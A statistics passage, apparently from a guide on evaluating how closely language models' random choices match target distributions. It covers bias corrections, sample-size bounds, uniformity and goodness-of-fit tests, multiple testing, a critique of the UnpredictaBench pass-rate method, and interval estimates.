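On average, the corrected squared distance ‖p̂ − q‖² − (1 − ‖p̂‖²)/(n − 1) equals the true squared distance ‖π − q‖² for every model, every target and every n of at least two, provided that the replies are independent draws from one distribution. For each action, the average squared gap between p̂(x) and q(x) is the true squared gap plus the variance π(x)(1 − π(x))/n. Over all actions, these variances sum to (1 − ‖π‖²)/n. Replacing π with p̂ in that sum would make it too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n, so the correction divides by n − 1 instead of n.

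In the running example, the squared gaps sum to 0.0036 + 0.0036 + 0.0144 = 0.0216. The sum of the squared frequencies is 0.6936, so the correction is 0.3064/99 = 0.0031, and D is 0.0185.

The correction can also be explained using pairs of replies. ‖p̂‖² is the chance that two replies picked at random, with replacement, name the same action. Some of these pairs consist of a reply and itself, which always match, so p̂ looks more concentrated than π. D leaves out these self-pairs. For the 100 replies, 69.05 percent of pairs match when self-pairs are excluded, compared with 69.36 percent (‖p̂‖²) when they are included. Arabi and colleagues use the same idea in training when they compare each reply only with the others in its group. They trace the unbiased estimate to work by Gretton and others on the maximum mean discrepancy, a more general family of distances that reduces to the Euclidean distance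 when two actions count as similar only if they are identical.

The amount subtracted depends on the model, unlike the baseline in excess TV. For the coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time, the true squared distance is 0.08. At n = 100, the uncorrected estimate averages 0.0842 and D averages 0.08. For a model that always answers scissors, ‖p̂‖² is 1, so the correction is zero.

D has disadvantages as a headline figure because it limits the change in expected payoff less directly than TV does and depends heavily on how many actions share the error. A model that always answers heads when the coin should be fair has a TV of 0.5 and a squared distance of 0.5. A model that should choose evenly among 100 actions but chooses evenly among only 50 of them also has a TV of 0.5, but its squared distance is 0.01. D is therefore better for comparing models on one target than for comparing results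 across targets. For a coin, the true TV is the square root of half the squared distance, but estimating it as the square root of D/2 brings back a bias.

D can also be negative. For example, it is −0.0046 when the counts are exactly 10, 20 and 70. D averages zero for a perfect sampler, so negative values in some runs balance positive values in others. An experimenter averaging D over many prompts should keep the negative values, because replacing them with zero would make a perfect sampler look biased again.

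## How many samples are needed?

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single run. The number of replies needed for a reliable answer depends on whether the experimenter wants to learn the model's whole action distribution π, test whether π equals the target q, estimate the distance between them, or estimate the probability of one action that the model seldom takes. The choice matters most when there are many actions. With 10,000 of them, learning π can take a hundred times as many replies as testing whether it equals q. The numbers below are for independent calls and a fixed π.

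### Learning the whole distribution

Learning π to within ε means collecting enough replies that TV(p̂, π) is at most ε, except with small probability δ. By the triangle inequality, the measured TV distance from any target is then within ε of the true one, so the same set of replies can be used for several targets.

Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, proves the standard result in two steps. The first bounds the average error. An action's average absolute gap is at most its standard error, √(π(1−π)/n), which is at most √(π/n). The sum of √π over k actions is at most √k, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Halving the total gives

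average TV(p̂, π) ≤ ½√(k/n),

which is at most ε/2 once n reaches k/ε².

The second step limits how far a single sample can stray from this average. Changing one reply lowers one action's frequency by 1/n and raises another's by 1/n, so it changes TV by at most 1/n. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any quantity that depends only slightly on each of many independent draws. Here it shows that TV exceeds its average by ε/2 or more with probability at most e^(−nε²/2). This is no more than δ once n reaches 2 ln(1/δ)/ε². Both conditions hold if

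n ≥ max(k/ε², 2 ln(1/δ)/ε²).

For three actions and ε = δ = 0.05, the two terms are 1,200 and 2,397, so about 2,400 replies are enough. Canonne's statement has ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which gives 2,952, because it also covers samples whose error is unusually small, which don't need to be ruled out.

Canonne's note contains a second proof that gives a much smaller number here. TV is the largest difference, over all sets of actions, between a set's frequency in the sample and its probability. If TV exceeds ε, the frequency of some set exceeds its probability by more than ε. For one fixed set, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the probability of this is at most e^(−2nε²). There are 2^k sets, so the probability that it happens for at least one of them is at most 2^k × e^(−2nε²). Setting this bound equal to δ gives n = (k ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2ε²), or 1,016 replies in the example.

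A 2003 bound by Weissman and colleagues uses 2^k − 2 in place of 2^k. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (Qian, Fruit and colleagues, 2020) restates it. The bound omits the empty set and the set of all actions because their sampled frequencies always match the target exactly. For three actions, this leaves six sets instead of eight and lowers the requirement to 958 replies.

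| Bound, with ε = δ = 0.05 | 3 actions | 10 actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error plus McDiarmid | 2,397 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| All sets of actions | 1,016 | 1,986 | 14,463 |
| All sets except the empty and the full one | 958 | 1,986 | 14,463 |

The first row is so high mainly because the proof allots half of ε to the average error and half to the deviation, regardless of how large each is. If the split can vary, the requirement for three actions falls to about 1,750 replies. For 1,000 actions, the bound with a variable split requires about 116,000 replies, compared with 139,000 for the bounds based on sets.

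These bounds all hold for any π, and they are cautious. For a model that chooses evenly among three actions, a normal approximation puts the number of replies needed at about 490, roughly half the best bound in the table. Canonne's note states that the number needed grows in proportion to (k + ln(1/δ))/ε², and that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Making δ ten times smaller therefore adds comparatively few replies.

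*Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) uses a version of the bound by Weissman and colleagues that depends on π. This version requires fewer samples when no set of actions has a probability near one half. For a model with probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7), the set with probability closest to one half is scissors (or its complement), and the number of samples required only drops from 958 to 905. For a model that takes one of two actions with probability 0.01, it drops from 738 to 315. The experimenter would need to know something about π beforehand to use these lower figures.

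Qian and colleagues argue that a bound without k, such as one in a 2017 paper by Agrawal and Jia, can't be right, because for a uniform π the typical error grows with √k. With 100 equally likely actions and a large sample, the average TV is about 3.97/√n. The bound without k would imply that TV exceeds 1.22/√n in only 5 percent of samples, but TV is usually about three times that.

The required number of samples doesn't depend on the number of actions, k, if the experimenter only needs each action's frequency to be within ε of its probability and doesn't mind if many small errors add up. Canonne's note shows that the requirement is then of order ln(1/δ)/ε². For numeric answers, 738 replies are enough to put every cumulative frequency within 0.05 of the true cumulative probability, with 95 percent confidence. This holds even for a continuous scale, where TV would be useless without bins.

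Some tasks have no list of possible actions, such as the request for the best music album ever. Cohen and colleagues give a bound for this case that uses only the observed frequencies. With probability at least 1 − δ,

TV(p̂, π) ≤ (1/√n) × the sum of √p̂ over the observed actions + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For the counts 4, 14 and 82 and δ = 0.05, the bound by Cohen and colleagues is 0.148 + 0.407 = 0.56, which is of little use. It is this large because it doesn't require knowing which answers the model might give. The bound by Weissman and colleagues uses the fact that there are only three actions, and is 0.155 for the same sample. With 10,000 replies in the same proportions, the bound by Cohen and colleagues would fall to 0.056.

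### Testing whether the model matches the target

Suppose a model should pick uniformly from the numbers 1 to 1,000, but picks uniformly from only 500 of them. Its true TV from the target is 0.5. Learning its distribution accurately would take thousands of replies, but 250 are enough to distinguish it from a perfect sampler, even though at least 750 of the numbers won't appear in those replies.

Counting pairs of replies that name the same number can distinguish the faulty model from a perfect sampler. The 250 replies form 250 × 249/2 = 31,125 pairs. Under a perfect sampler, each pair matches with probability 1/1,000, so about 31 pairs match on average. For the faulty model, the probability is 1/500 and the average is about 62. The standard deviations are about 5.6 and 7.9, so a cutoff of 45 matching pairs would misclassify either source in about 1 percent of runs.

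This works for any departure from a uniform target because, as *Concentration Bounds for the Collision Estimator* (2020) explains, the uniform distribution has the smallest possible probability of a coincidence, 1/k. Any other π has a higher one, and the excess is exactly the sum of the squared gaps between π and the target. (For a uniform target, the unbiased squared distance D is therefore just the observed share of matching pairs minus 1/k.)

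If TV is at least ε, the absolute gaps sum to at least 2ε, so the squared gaps sum to at least 4ε²/k. Among roughly n²/2 pairs, the model produces at least 2n²ε²/k more coincidences than a perfect sampler would on average. The perfect sampler's own count has a standard deviation of about n/√(2k). Dividing one by the other gives

excess / standard deviation ≥ 2.8 × nε²/√k.

The excess becomes detectable once n reaches some multiple of √k/ε². The square root appears because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of replies. For the same reason, a group of only 23 people has an even chance of containing a shared birthday. With far fewer than √k replies there are usually no coincidences, so a uniform source is hard to tell from one that uses only half of the numbers.

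Paninski showed in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data* that this rate is both sufficient and necessary. The calculation above is not a full proof, because a nonuniform model's count can vary much more than a perfect sampler's. For a long time, the known guarantees for pair counting had the right dependence on k but required too many samples when ε was small. Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues (2016) showed in *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* that pair counting in fact needs as few samples as any test can, up to constant factors.

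Paninski's test uses the number of unique elements in the sample instead of counting pairs. This makes sense when most actions can't appear more than once or twice. With four equally likely actions and 100 replies, every action will almost certainly appear many times, so the number of unique elements is uninformative. *Differentially Private Identity and Closeness Testing of Discrete Distributions* (2017), which adapts both tests to protect the privacy of the people in the data, found that its version of Paninski's test worked only when the sample was smaller than the number of actions. Its version of the pair-counting test doesn't have this limit.

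For a target that isn't uniform, the number of actions can be a poor guide to the difficulty. Cohen and colleagues report a result by Valiant and Valiant in which a different quantity takes the place of √k. It is close to

(the sum of q^(2/3) over all actions)^(3/2).

For a uniform target this equals √k. For rock, paper and scissors it is 1.56, compared with 1.73 for an even choice among three. Now suppose a target gives 0.99 to one action and divides the remaining 0.01 evenly among 1,000 others. The quantity is only 1.76, so testing this target is about as hard as testing an even three-way choice. The 1,000 rare actions scarcely matter because together they hold too little of the target's probability. (If the model overuses them, their combined frequency gives it away.)

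Testing requires more samples when q is also unknown, as when comparing two models to see whether they choose actions with the same probabilities. For a fixed ε, the number of samples from each model must grow at least as fast as k^(2/3), according to *Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (2010).

### Estimating the distance itself

A test can detect a departure without revealing its size. In the example with 1,000 numbers, the model that uses only half of them has a TV of 0.5 and averages 62 matching pairs in 250 replies. A model that picks one number 3.3 percent of the time and all the others equally often also averages 62 matching pairs, but its TV is only 0.03.

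Measuring TV directly doesn't help at this sample size. A perfect sampler has a true TV of 0, but with 250 replies its measured TV averages 0.78, because that is the share of the 1,000 numbers it misses. The model that uses only half of the numbers averages 0.80, though its true TV is 0.5.

If the experimenter knew in advance which actions the model overproduces, TV could be estimated from the excess frequency of that one set, with a standard error of at most 0.5/√n. About 385 replies would then give TV to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence, for any number of actions. The measured TV is almost this accurate when every action's gap is clearly positive or clearly negative. But each action whose probability is close to the target adds an absolute gap of about √(q/n) that is mostly noise. Over k equally likely actions, these gaps total about √(k/n), the same as the error in learning π.

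Jiao, Han and Weissman (2017), in *Minimax Estimation of the $L_1$ Distance*, found the best possible rate for estimating the sum of absolute gaps, which is twice TV. With a suitable estimator, the worst-case error falls from order √(k/n) to order √(k/(n ln n)), so the number of replies needed falls from roughly k/ε² to roughly k/(ε² ln k). Estimating this one number therefore saves only a logarithmic factor compared with learning the whole distribution.

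Their estimator sorts the actions into those clearly above the target, those clearly below it, and those too close to the target to tell, meaning the gap is less than about √(q ln n/n). For the clear cases it uses the ordinary signed gap. For the close ones it replaces the absolute value |π(x) − q(x)| with a polynomial in π(x), which can be estimated without bias. The polynomial can only approximate the sharp corner of the absolute value, and at degree d its error is proportional to the width of the range divided by d. Taking d proportional to ln n gives an error of about √(q/(n ln n)) per action, instead of √(q/n). A higher degree would reduce this error further but make the estimate too variable.

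Simpler corrections don't achieve the same improvement. Jiao and colleagues show that if an experimenter estimates π by any method that ignores q, such as smoothing the counts, and then computes the distance from q, the worst-case error is essentially no better than with the raw frequencies.

The next table compares the three rates for ε = 0.1, with every unknown constant set to 1. The numbers show only how the requirements grow, so nobody should use them as actual sample sizes.

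| Number of actions | Testing, √k/ε² | Estimating TV, k/(ε² ln k) | Learning, k/ε² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | 289 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2,171 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 109,000 | 1,000,000 |

With four actions, the differences between the columns are small enough that the hidden constants could reverse them. Jiao and colleagues also point out that their rate, in the middle column, can't hold when the number of actions is fixed and the sample keeps growing, because the error would then shrink faster than 1/√n, which is impossible. For a choice among a handful of actions, such as rock, paper and scissors, the plain measured TV is good enough once there are several hundred replies. The theory becomes useful for tasks such as picking a random number from a long range.

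Finding which of two candidate distributions is nearer to π takes few samples even when there are many actions, because the experimenter doesn't have to estimate either distance. She takes the set of actions that are more probable under the first candidate than under the second, and checks whether the set's observed frequency is closer to its probability under the first or the second. For example, a model told to play (0.1, 0.2, 0.7) might ignore the numbers and choose evenly. Scissors is the only action more probable under the target than under an even choice, at 0.70 against 0.33. Its observed frequency of 0.82 is nearer to 0.70, so the target is the better description.

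Choosing between two known candidate distributions takes on the order of 1/ε² replies for any k. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2020), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, credit this result to Yatracos and explain that the chosen candidate may be up to three times as far from π as the better one, plus ε. No rule that has to name one of the two can reliably guarantee a smaller factor. Because the method needs both candidates to be known, it also can't rank two models by their distance from one target.

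### Measuring a rare action

An experimenter can know π to within 0.05 in TV and still know almost nothing about an action with probability 0.01. For such an action the relative error is more informative. Dividing the standard error by the probability gives

relative standard error = √((1 − π)/(nπ)),

where π is the probability of that one action. To measure a probability of 0.01 with a relative standard error of 10 percent, n has to be 0.99/(0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900. For a probability of 0.1 the number is 900, and for 0.001 it is 99,900. In each case the action appears about 100 times, so the precision depends mainly on how often the experimenter has seen the action and not on the total number of replies. In the running example, rock appeared four times, which gives a relative standard error of about 49 percent.

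An experimenter can keep sampling until the action has appeared 100 times. The relative error will then be about 10 percent or less, however rare the action is. She should set a maximum number of calls in advance, because the sampling would never end if the model never took the action.

If the action never appears, its estimated standard error is zero, which is obviously wrong. The rule of three gives a sensible limit instead. An action with probability π is absent from n draws with probability (1 − π)^n. This equals 5 percent when n × ln(1 − π) = −3.0, and for small π the logarithm is nearly −π, so

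95 percent upper bound on π ≈ 3/n.

If an action never appears in n independent samples, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its probability is about 3/n. An action with a larger probability would appear at least once in more than 95 percent of sets of n samples. If the action appears exactly once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The agent that should refer one case in 100 to a human reviewer referred none of the first 100, but its referral rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Four models in the study by Zhao and colleagues never produced the "Other" ethnic category in 1,000 calls, which is much stronger evidence of a departure from the target. Their probabilities for that category are below about 0.3 percent, less than a tenth of the 3.4 percent target. For a target of one in 1,000, the upper bound on the referral rate would fall below the target only after 2,995 cases without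 a referral.

The rule of three also explains why no sample size is enough to estimate the KL divergence from the target to the model, KL(q‖π), for every model. For example, three agents could have the same target referral rate of 0.01, but the first refers one case in a billion, the second one in 10^100, and the third none. A million replies from any of them will almost certainly contain no referrals, so the samples look the same, but KL(q‖π) is 0.15 nats for the first agent, 2.25 for the second and infinite for the third. A larger sample wouldn't solve this, because for any n some probabilities are too small to distinguish from zero, and KL(q‖π) grows without limit as the model's referral probability approaches zero.

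The data can still give a lower bound on KL. After 1,000 cases without a referral, π is at most about 0.003, so KL(q‖π) is at least 0.005 nats. After 10,000 such cases, it is at least 0.025 nats. An upper bound requires an additional assumption, such as a known minimum probability for every action the model can take. TV and JS don't have this problem, since a change from one in a billion to zero barely affects them.

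### A budget for 50 prompts

Suppose an experimenter has 50 prompts, each asking a model to choose among four actions with equal probability, and can collect 100, 500 or 5,000 replies per prompt.

| Replies per prompt | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total calls | 5,000 | 25,000 | 250,000 |
| Perfect sampler's average TV | 0.069 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 95% limit on TV(p̂, π), one prompt | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
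| The same limit, all 50 prompts at once | 0.218 | 0.098 | 0.031 |
| 95% margin for an action with probability 0.25 | ±0.085 | ±0.038 | ±0.012 |
| Relative standard error at probability 0.01 | 99% | 44% | 14% |
| 95% upper bound for an action never seen | 0.030 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |

Both rows of limits use the bound by Weissman and colleagues. The second row allows each prompt an error probability of 0.05/50 = 0.001, so that all 50 limits hold simultaneously with 95 percent confidence. The limits in both rows are higher than necessary. For example, with a perfect sampler and 100 replies, the measured TV exceeds about 0.12 in 5 percent of samples, but the bound gives a limit of 0.168.

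With 100 replies per prompt, the experimenter can identify models that ignore the instruction. A model that always gives the same answer has a TV of 0.75, and Gemini-3.1 Pro's choices among the four servers had a TV of about 0.5. But she couldn't reliably tell a TV of 0.05 from zero on a single prompt. With 500 replies she can detect a TV of 0.1, and with 5,000 she can detect 0.03. Even with 5,000 replies, the relative standard error for an action with probability 0.01 is 14 percent. If the experiment is meant to study rare actions, it makes more sense to use most of the calls on the few prompts that contain them.

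Averaging over prompts reduces random error but doesn't lower the perfect-sampler baseline. For a perfect sampler and 100 replies per prompt, the measured TV has a standard deviation of about 0.030 from run to run, so the average over 50 prompts has a standard error of 0.030/√50 = 0.004. But the average stays at the baseline of 0.069 however many prompts there are. A report of "mean TV 0.069 ± 0.004" would therefore place a perfect sampler 16 standard errors from zero. Increasing the replies to 5,000 per prompt doesn't change that ratio, because the baseline and the standard error shrink by the same factor.

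KL behaves the same way, and the problem grows with the number of actions. Mardia and colleagues show that for a uniform π over k actions and n replies, with at least 15 replies per action, the average of KL(p̂‖π) is of order k/n and its standard deviation is at most of order √k/n. With four actions and 100 replies, the average is about 0.015 nats and the standard deviation about 0.012. With 1,001 actions and a large sample, the average is about 22 times the standard deviation, so the estimate from even a single prompt is stable but misleading.

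Averaging over prompts does make the unbiased squared distance D more reliable. Suppose a model's true probabilities are (0.30, 0.20, 0.25, 0.25) on every prompt, a squared distance of 0.005 from the target. With 100 replies to one prompt, a perfect sampler's D has a standard deviation of 0.006, so a departure of this size is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Over 50 prompts, the perfect sampler's average D is zero with a standard error of 0.0009, and the model's average of 0.005 is easy to detect. The 5,000 replies can therefore show that the model departs from its targets in general, but not on which prompts. Pooling the replies into a single set of frequencies would also reduce the noise, but opposite errors could then cancel, as they did for Gemma 4.

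Collecting more replies per prompt also does little to make the average TV more precise if the true TV varies between prompts. Suppose it varies with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the 50 prompts are a random sample of those that matter. With 100 replies per prompt, sampling error adds a standard deviation of at most 0.05 to each prompt's TV, so the average has a standard error of at most 0.016. Raising the replies to 5,000 per prompt only lowers this to 0.014. Using 200 prompts with 100 replies each would lower it to 0.008, with less than a tenth of the calls needed for 5,000 replies on each of 50 prompts. The baseline still has to be dealt with separately.

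A sensible compromise is to send every prompt 100 times, then collect 5,000 more replies to each of the five prompts with the highest measured TV. For 50 prompts, this takes 30,000 calls, compared with 250,000 for sending every prompt 5,000 times. The final estimates for those five should use only the new replies, because choosing prompts for their high measured TV biases the first estimates upward. If a perfect sampler answered all 50 prompts, the five highest first estimates would average about 0.12, even though the true TV is zero.

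## How can a real departure be told from sampling noise?

The 100 replies in the running example have a TV of 0.12 from their target, while a perfect sampler averages 0.046. To judge whether chance can explain the difference, an experimenter can use a goodness-of-fit test, which works out how often a perfect sampler would stray at least this far from the target. This frequency is the p-value, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as a significant departure.

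### Three tests on the same replies

Pearson's chi-square test takes the difference between each count and its expected value, squares it and divides by the expected value.

| Action | Count | Expected count | Squared difference / expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 4 | 10 | 3.60 |
| Paper | 14 | 20 | 1.80 |
| Scissors | 82 | 70 | 2.06 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 7.46 |

For a perfect sampler with large expected counts, the total approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of actions. We subtract one because the other counts determine the last. With two degrees of freedom, the probability of a total of x or more is e^(−x/2), so the p-value is 0.024.

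The likelihood-ratio test compares G = 2n × KL(p̂‖q) with the same distribution. Here G is 8.63 and the p-value is 0.013, which is smaller than Pearson's because G gives more weight to the shortage of rock. The p-value is also 1/75, the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio between the observed frequencies and the target, but this holds only when there are three actions.

The third test needs no formula for the distribution. The experimenter takes the simulated sets of 100 draws from the baseline and finds the share with a TV of at least 0.12. The exact probability is 0.014, so about 140 sets in 10,000 would reach that value. About half of the 140 have a TV of exactly 0.12, and a program that leaves them out, through a strict inequality or a rounding error, would report 0.007. Comparing whole-number counts avoids the rounding error.

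All three p-values are below 0.05, so chance is a poor but possible explanation for these replies. The probability that the model is a perfect sampler also depends on how plausible that was before seeing the replies, so the p-value doesn't measure it.

Simulation also works when the hypothesis doesn't specify every probability. For example, "rock and paper are equally likely" doesn't fix the probability of scissors. The experimenter then estimates the missing probability from the data and simulates from the fitted distribution. *Bootstrapping not under the null?* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, such a test has the intended false-alarm rate in large samples.

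The tests all assume independent draws from a fixed distribution. Buran and Čadek report in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* that repeated evaluations of language models often vary more than binomial sampling predicts. When that happens, these p-values are too small.

### When expected counts are small

The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when a perfect sampler would produce some action only a few times. A common rule of thumb is to require an expected count of at least 5 for every action. The smallest expected count in the running example is 10.

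The agent that should refer one case in 100 to a human reviewer is expected to make one referral in 100 cases. At the 5 percent level, Pearson's test rejects the agent if it makes three or more referrals, which a perfect sampler does 7.9 percent of the time. The likelihood-ratio test rejects only at four or more, which happens 1.8 percent of the time. Neither test has the intended 5 percent false-alarm rate.

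The errors get worse as the action gets rarer. If the target is one referral in 1,000, a single referral in 100 cases gives a Pearson p-value of 0.004, even though a perfect sampler makes at least one referral in 9.5 percent of such samples. The simulation test avoids this problem because it uses the actual distribution of the counts.

### Why a p-value is not a distance

A p-value depends on both the number of replies and the size of the departure. Suppose a model should simulate a fair coin but returns heads 55 percent of the time. The true TV is 0.05 for any number of flips n, but the average G grows with n and is about 1 + 2n × KL(π‖q), where 1 is the average for a perfect sampler.

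| Flips | True TV | Average G | p-value for that G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 11 | 0.0009 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 101 | about 10^−23 |

The tiny p-value in the last row means the departure is almost certainly real, not that it is large. A small, harmless departure can have a lower p-value than a serious one. With 5,100 heads in 10,000 flips, the measured TV is 0.01 and the p-value is 0.046, while with 8 heads in 10 flips, the measured TV is 0.30 but the exact p-value is 0.11.

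The probability that a test detects a given departure is its power. With 100 flips, Pearson's test detects the 55 percent coin less than a fifth of the time, so a nonsignificant result says little about whether the coin is fair. To find how many flips would give 80 percent power, note that the test rejects when the frequency of heads is more than 1.96 × 0.5/√n from one half. For 80 percent of samples to pass this cutoff, the cutoff has to be 0.84 standard errors below 0.55. This gives

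1.96 × 0.5/√n + 0.84 × 0.497/√n = 0.05,

or n of about 780. Detecting a departure half as large takes about four times as many flips.

An experimenter should report the distance and the number of replies along with any p-value, and work out the test's power before collecting the data.

### Testing many prompts

If a perfect sampler answers 50 prompts and the experimenter tests each at the 5 percent level, an average of 2.5 prompts will look like failures. The chance of at least one false alarm is 92 percent.

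The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a prompt counts as a departure only if its p-value is below 0.05/50 = 0.001. The probability of any false alarm is then at most 5 percent. The running example, with p-values between 0.013 and 0.024, would not pass if it were one of 50 prompts. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and sometimes detects more departures. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/50, the next with 0.05/49, and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

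Stricter significance levels require more replies. At a level of 0.001, detecting the 55 percent coin with 80 percent power takes about 1,700 flips per prompt instead of 780. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict because it controls the expected share of false alarms among the prompts it flags, not the chance of any false alarm. That is often enough for choosing prompts to examine more closely.

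To test whether the model departs from its targets at all, the experimenter can add up G over the prompts. With 50 fair-coin prompts and 100 flips each, a perfect sampler's total averages about 50, with a standard deviation of 10. A model that gives 55 percent heads on every prompt averages about 100, five standard deviations higher, although most of its prompts would pass the test on their own. G is never negative, so a bias towards heads on some prompts doesn't cancel a bias towards tails on others.

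### UnpredictaBench and its pass rates

*UNPREDICTABENCH* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest set of such tests on language models. In each of its 448 tasks, the model has to produce one random outcome. Some tasks name the distribution, such as a Poisson distribution with a rate of 18. Others describe a situation or show a short program, and the model has to work out the distribution. There are also 20 list-shuffling tasks and 30 scenarios from computing, such as which of three copies of a database responds first. GPT-5.4 wrote 398 of the tasks and a human annotator wrote the other 50.

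Each of 20 models gave 100 independent replies per task, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning switched off. A two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test then compared these replies with 10,000 draws from the true distribution. For every value x, the test compares the share of each sample at or below x. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. A model passes a task if the p-value is at least 0.0001, and its score, KS@100, is the percentage of tasks it passes.

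They also computed the score for smaller numbers of replies. For a continuous target, the first row below shows approximately the largest gap that still passes, calculated from the KS distribution. The other rows show pass rates in percent.

| Replies per task | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap that passes | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| Nemotron-3 Super 120B | 88.6 | 77.2 | 51.9 | 32.6 |
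| GPT-4o | 89.0 | 74.2 | 42.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.3 | 68.5 | 37.6 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 79.7 | 58.6 | 34.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1 | 63.0 | 30.8 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 33.8 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 63.8 | 30.5 | 8.3 | 2.9 |

At 100 replies, Nemotron-3 Super had the highest score and Phi-3.5 Mini the lowest. A Python random number generator passed every task. On the text and code tasks, Nemotron-3 Super's average score rose by only one point with reasoning on, but it rose from 5.2 percent to 39.6 percent when the temperature was raised from 0.1 to 1.2.

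The pass rates fall from left to right because the test gets stricter as the number of replies grows. With 10 replies, a model that always gave the median of a continuous target would pass, since the largest gap would be about 0.5. With 100 replies, it would easily fail. This probably explains much of the steep fall for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which gave nearly the same answer on every call in several of the tasks that Abaskohi and colleagues plotted. Rankings also depend on the number of replies. GPT-5.4 is ahead of Qwen3.5-2B at 20 replies but behind it at 50.

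Every model scores 100 percent with a single reply because no reply could fail the test. Even a reply outside the entire reference sample has a p-value of 2/10,001, or about 0.0002, which is above the threshold. The paper acknowledges this in the caption to the results, but its text presents the scores as confirmation that each model can produce a plausible value.

Abaskohi and colleagues chose the low threshold of 0.0001 so that the test would rarely fail a correct sampler. If all the targets were continuous, a perfect sampler would fail about 22 of the 448 tasks at the usual 0.05, but at 0.0001 it would pass all of them in about 96 percent of runs. The threshold is close to the Bonferroni value for 448 tests, 0.05/448 = 0.00011. They preferred the KS test because it needs only samples from the true process, so it works even when nobody can write down the probabilities. Raising the number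 of replies is then a simple way to make the benchmark harder.

Because the threshold is low, a model can pass despite a large departure from the target. A coin that should be fair but lands heads 60 percent of the time would almost always pass with 100 flips. With 1,000 flips, the largest passing gap is about 0.07, and the coin would fail about 95 percent of the time. If one outcome has a probability of 0.8, a model that always gives that outcome has a gap of at most about 0.2 and passes at 100 replies without randomizing. Across models, pass rates were highest for two-outcome (Bernoulli) targets, at 43 percent. Abaskohi and colleagues attribute this to familiarity and the small number of outcomes, but the test's leniency may also contribute.

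The KS test suits continuous numbers better than named actions. Its statistic, the largest gap between cumulative frequencies, depends on the order in which the actions are listed. In the running example, it is 0.12 for the order rock, paper, scissors but only 0.06 for rock, scissors, paper. *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions* (Bastian, Dette and Koletzko, 2023) mentions this as a known drawback of comparing cumulative frequencies. The standard KS p-value is also too large when many replies are identical. For the first order it is about 0.1, while simulating the same statistic gives a p-value of 0.012.

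For shuffling tasks, the benchmark tests only which item comes first. A model shuffling three items could therefore pass by picking the first at random and always leaving the other two in their original order. It would never produce three of the six possible orders, and its TV from a uniform shuffle would be 0.5.

A pass rate doesn't measure average distance either, because a model can match more targets than another and still miss the remaining ones by more. On text tasks, Nemotron-3 Super had a pass rate of 40 percent and GPT-5.4 had 10.5 percent, but Nemotron's average JS divergence was larger, at 0.48 compared with 0.30. The main text describes the two measures as broadly consistent, though an appendix notes the tension for Nemotron.

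### Intervals for frequencies and distances

An interval shows which distances are compatible with the replies, unlike a p-value or a pass rate. Intervals are easier to construct for the frequency of a single action than for a distance. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions. The usual interval, the observed frequency plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 questions, its nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. Bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small samples. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, and either takes only a few lines of code.

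The same calculation applies to an action's frequency among repeated replies. The 95 percent Wilson intervals for the running example are as follows.

| Action | Target | Observed | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.016 to 0.098 |
| Paper | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.085 to 0.221 |
| Scissors | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.733 to 0.883 |

The targets for rock and scissors are outside their intervals, though rock's is only barely outside. For an action that never appears in 100 replies, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 0.037.

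An interval for TV is harder to get. The ordinary bootstrap draws 100 replies with replacement from the observed ones, computes their TV from the target, repeats this many times, and takes the middle 95 percent of the results. This gives about 0.05 to 0.19 for the running example, but the lower end would be above zero for any set of 100 replies, even from a perfect sampler. For it to be zero, at least 2.5 percent of the resamples would need to have the exact counts 10, 20 and 70, and a resample has at most a 1.3 percent chance of that, whatever the original replies were.

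Resampling adds noise to frequencies that are already noisy, so for a perfect sampler, the TV of the resamples is on average about 1.4 times the measured TV. More replies make both smaller but leave the ratio unchanged.

Fang and Santos (2014) show in *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* that when an estimate is normally distributed in large samples, the standard bootstrap works for a function of it only if the function is differentiable at the true value. One of their examples is the absolute value of a mean, which has a corner at zero. TV has such a corner wherever an action's probability equals its target, so the bootstrap fails for a model that matches the target exactly and can fail for one that matches only a single target probability.

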